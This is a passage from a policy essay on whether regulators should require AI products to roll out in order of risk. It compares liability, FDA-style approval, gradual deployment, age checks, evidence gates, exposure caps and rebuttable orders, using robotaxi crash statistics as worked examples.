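The main objection to requiring a risk-ordered rollout is that courts can punish companies after they cause harm, so no one has to predict the harm beforehand. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Encode, an AI policy group, that the US approach to computing is "much more ex-post and responsive in character".

This works best when victims can identify the cause of an injury. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that proving liability and causation is a major barrier with AI, and that large technology companies often budget for fines as a normal cost. Robotaxis are an easier case because a crash has a time, a place and usually a recording. Cruise, for example, lost its robotaxi business after a crash.

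Insurance prices could influence the order of rollout without any official ranking. Jang notes that under the insurance model, a regulator could ask which existing cities had determined the price for a new one. An insurer worried about the worst plausible case might charge about three times as much in Miami as in Denver, because Jang's range extends to 11.3 crashes per million miles for Miami and 3.9 for Denver. It might do so even though Jang's middle estimate is lower for Miami. Those prices would give a company a reason to enter Denver, the more predictable city, first. But the insurer prices only what the company might owe, so harms that nobody can sue over would still cost the company nothing.

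In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a uniform tax can't correct the order of rollout, and setting a tax for each sector requires much the same knowledge as ranking sectors by risk. The case for requiring a risk-ordered rollout is therefore stronger for AI companions or disinformation, where victims struggle to prove a claim, than for ordinary road crashes.

### Proposals for drug-style approval

The most detailed proposal is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute, a British research group, interviewed 20 experts and compared the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It recommended that developers prove a model is safe before selling it, and that sector regulators separately approve high-risk uses. High-risk uses would then need a second approval, which would roughly order the rollout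 by risk.

The institute acknowledged that compliance costs could favour large companies, that the FDA assesses products in narrow contexts, and that regulators might depend too heavily on industry. By July 2026 it wanted a British regulator with the power to demand access to models and set conditions for their public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

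AI Now didn't take a position on whether to create a new agency. It concluded that approval suits particular applications better than base models, because nobody can predict every harm a general model might cause. But it found that the FDA has the most power before a product reaches the market, when companies have the strongest reason to cooperate. It also pointed out that the FDA requires evidence that a drug works, whereas AI policy mostly concerns safety. Without evidence of a product's benefits, nobody can say how much people lose when its release is delayed.

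More recent proposals vary in scope. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing before use and ban the most dangerous systems. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes requiring approval only for AI companions, to protect children. It treats recalls as the most urgent tool because many of these products are already on sale.

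Approval alone doesn't create a rollout order, since a regulator could approve a model for everyone and every use on the same day. The Brookings proposal comes closer because it singles out one use and one vulnerable group. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) makes a related criticism of laboratory tests before release, arguing that protecting people takes oversight throughout development and use.

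### The case for early wide release

OpenAI has made the best-known case for learning through release. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect very powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would have made extreme caution with earlier systems good practice. It now expects continuous progress, in which people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and gives society time to adapt.

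Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's post puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. According to Fortune (2025), he was concerned about a bias towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The post is less one-sided than his objection suggests, because it accepts that the company may limit some future models to trusted users or controlled environments.

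OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use. The company presents this as support for gradual deployment. The episode is good evidence that companies need real use to find some faults, but a small, closely watched group of users was enough to find these.

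The argument for wide release is stronger for rare harms, which a company may see only after millions of uses. That may justify letting many people use a product, but it isn't a reason to include children or people in crisis from the first day.

### Confining a general-purpose AI product

Developers of general-purpose AI can't easily release a model for one use at a time, because users can ask it about anything. Even dividing users by nationality can be hard. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey.

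Age checks are more practical but make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and software misclassifies one in ten minors and one in ten adults. Ten minors would get the adult version and 90 adults would get the restricted one, so half of all restricted users would be adults. Those adults could regain the adult version through a second check, such as an identity document, though some won't want to provide one.

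Limits on functions are easier to enforce than limits on topics, because a developer has much more control over what its product can do than over what people ask it. A developer could release a chatbot without memory of past conversations, access to medical records or the ability to buy things, and add each function after a review. This would slow the growth of some risks, such as emotional dependence on a companion that remembers past conversations, but people could still ask about drug doses.

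Delaying access for some users works when the danger depends on who has the model, as with hacking tools. But governments may choose the first users for other reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order that gives the government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. This sequence follows national security interests and may have little to do with ordinary users' safety.

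None of these limits lasts once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let others run the model themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of release.

### Who should set the order

Developers know more about their products than regulators do, but they bear only part of the harm those products cause. Competition can also push them to rush. Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if both waited and 6 if both rushed, while a company that rushed alone would earn 12 and leave its rival with 4. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 6 instead of 10. A regulator can solve this by making both wait, which neither company can do alone.

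Regulators may lack the knowledge to choose a good order, but some governments are acquiring it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and published findings six days after the company announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A government can work this fast when it employs specialists and the developer cooperates. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that the British testers rely on voluntary access and can't act on what they find.

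Critics of licensing worry more about how governments would use licensing power. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) warns of capture by industry, political retaliation and legal uncertainty. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. But he thinks the informal US system of 2026 is worse in some ways, because nobody outside it knows what makes a model too dangerous or safe enough, and companies have no clear way to appeal.

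The concern about capture also applies to the FDA. AI Now notes that drug companies' fees fund the FDA's reviews and that the agency must regularly account to those companies for its budget. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that FDA approval has held back promising medicines. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws within each industry and asks who would set the criteria for judging a model safe. Lorica's approach has a practical advantage for ordering uses by risk, because a medical regulator is better placed to rank health uses than an agency that must also rank tutoring and hacking.

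Whoever sets the rollout order needs legal authority over ordinary harms. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes a draft law that would let the US government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under a law like that, officials couldn't delay companion chatbots for children, even with clear evidence of harm.

Some proposals divide the work. The US framework with hazard levels would place independent examiners inside AI companies, where they could see the developer's data directly instead of relying on its account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a government department, but it would share the FDA's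 problem of relying on money from the industry it regulates.

### Evidence gates, exposure caps and rebuttable orders

A regulator can state in advance what results a product must achieve before it can be used in the next setting. This evidence gate is a middle option between requiring a fixed order and requiring none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues for relying on this kind of verifiable evidence rather than on trust in institutions.

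How fair a gate is depends on how many miles it requires and how many crashes it allows. A robotaxi fleet that drove 920,000 miles in Austin without an injury crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers there. But a fleet as good as Waymo's would fail that test 38 percent of the time through bad luck. Allowing up to two crashes in 1.94 million miles gives the same confidence, and the good fleet would pass 92 percent of the time. The longer test would fail fewer safe fleets, but it would also expose more people to unsafe ones.

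An exposure cap limits how many people a mistake can affect. Suppose a regulator fears that a harm could occur 50 times per million uses and will accept about five cases before its next decision. It would allow 100,000 uses. If no case appeared, a rate above 30 per million would be unlikely, so the regulator could allow about 167,000 more under the same five-case limit. If those uses also produced no cases, it could allow about another 445,000.

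Caps on deployment size can differ by setting, so a company could enter a risky setting immediately but grow slowly there. This avoids the main weakness of a strict order, that safe settings may never reveal the faults that matter in risky ones. It works only if companies detect and report harm before the next stage begins.

Under a rebuttable order, the regulator publishes a default sequence, and a company can depart from it by producing good enough data. The default for robotaxis might put dense city centres after suburbs. Waymo could now rebut it by showing that its cars prevent more injuries in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Cruise couldn't have done so in 2023, when its cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's in San Francisco. The rule would have given the two companies different orders, which is appropriate because the risk depends on the product as well as the place.

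This design relies on the company to supply the evidence because it has the data, but the company may submit only the data that help it, so someone independent has to check them. New companies would have no record and would have to follow the default, which would give established companies an advantage. People whom the default keeps waiting, such as children who need a medicine, should also be able to challenge it, because a company with little to earn from them may not do so. The regulator would also need a deadline for answering, because a long delay could have the same effect as a ban.
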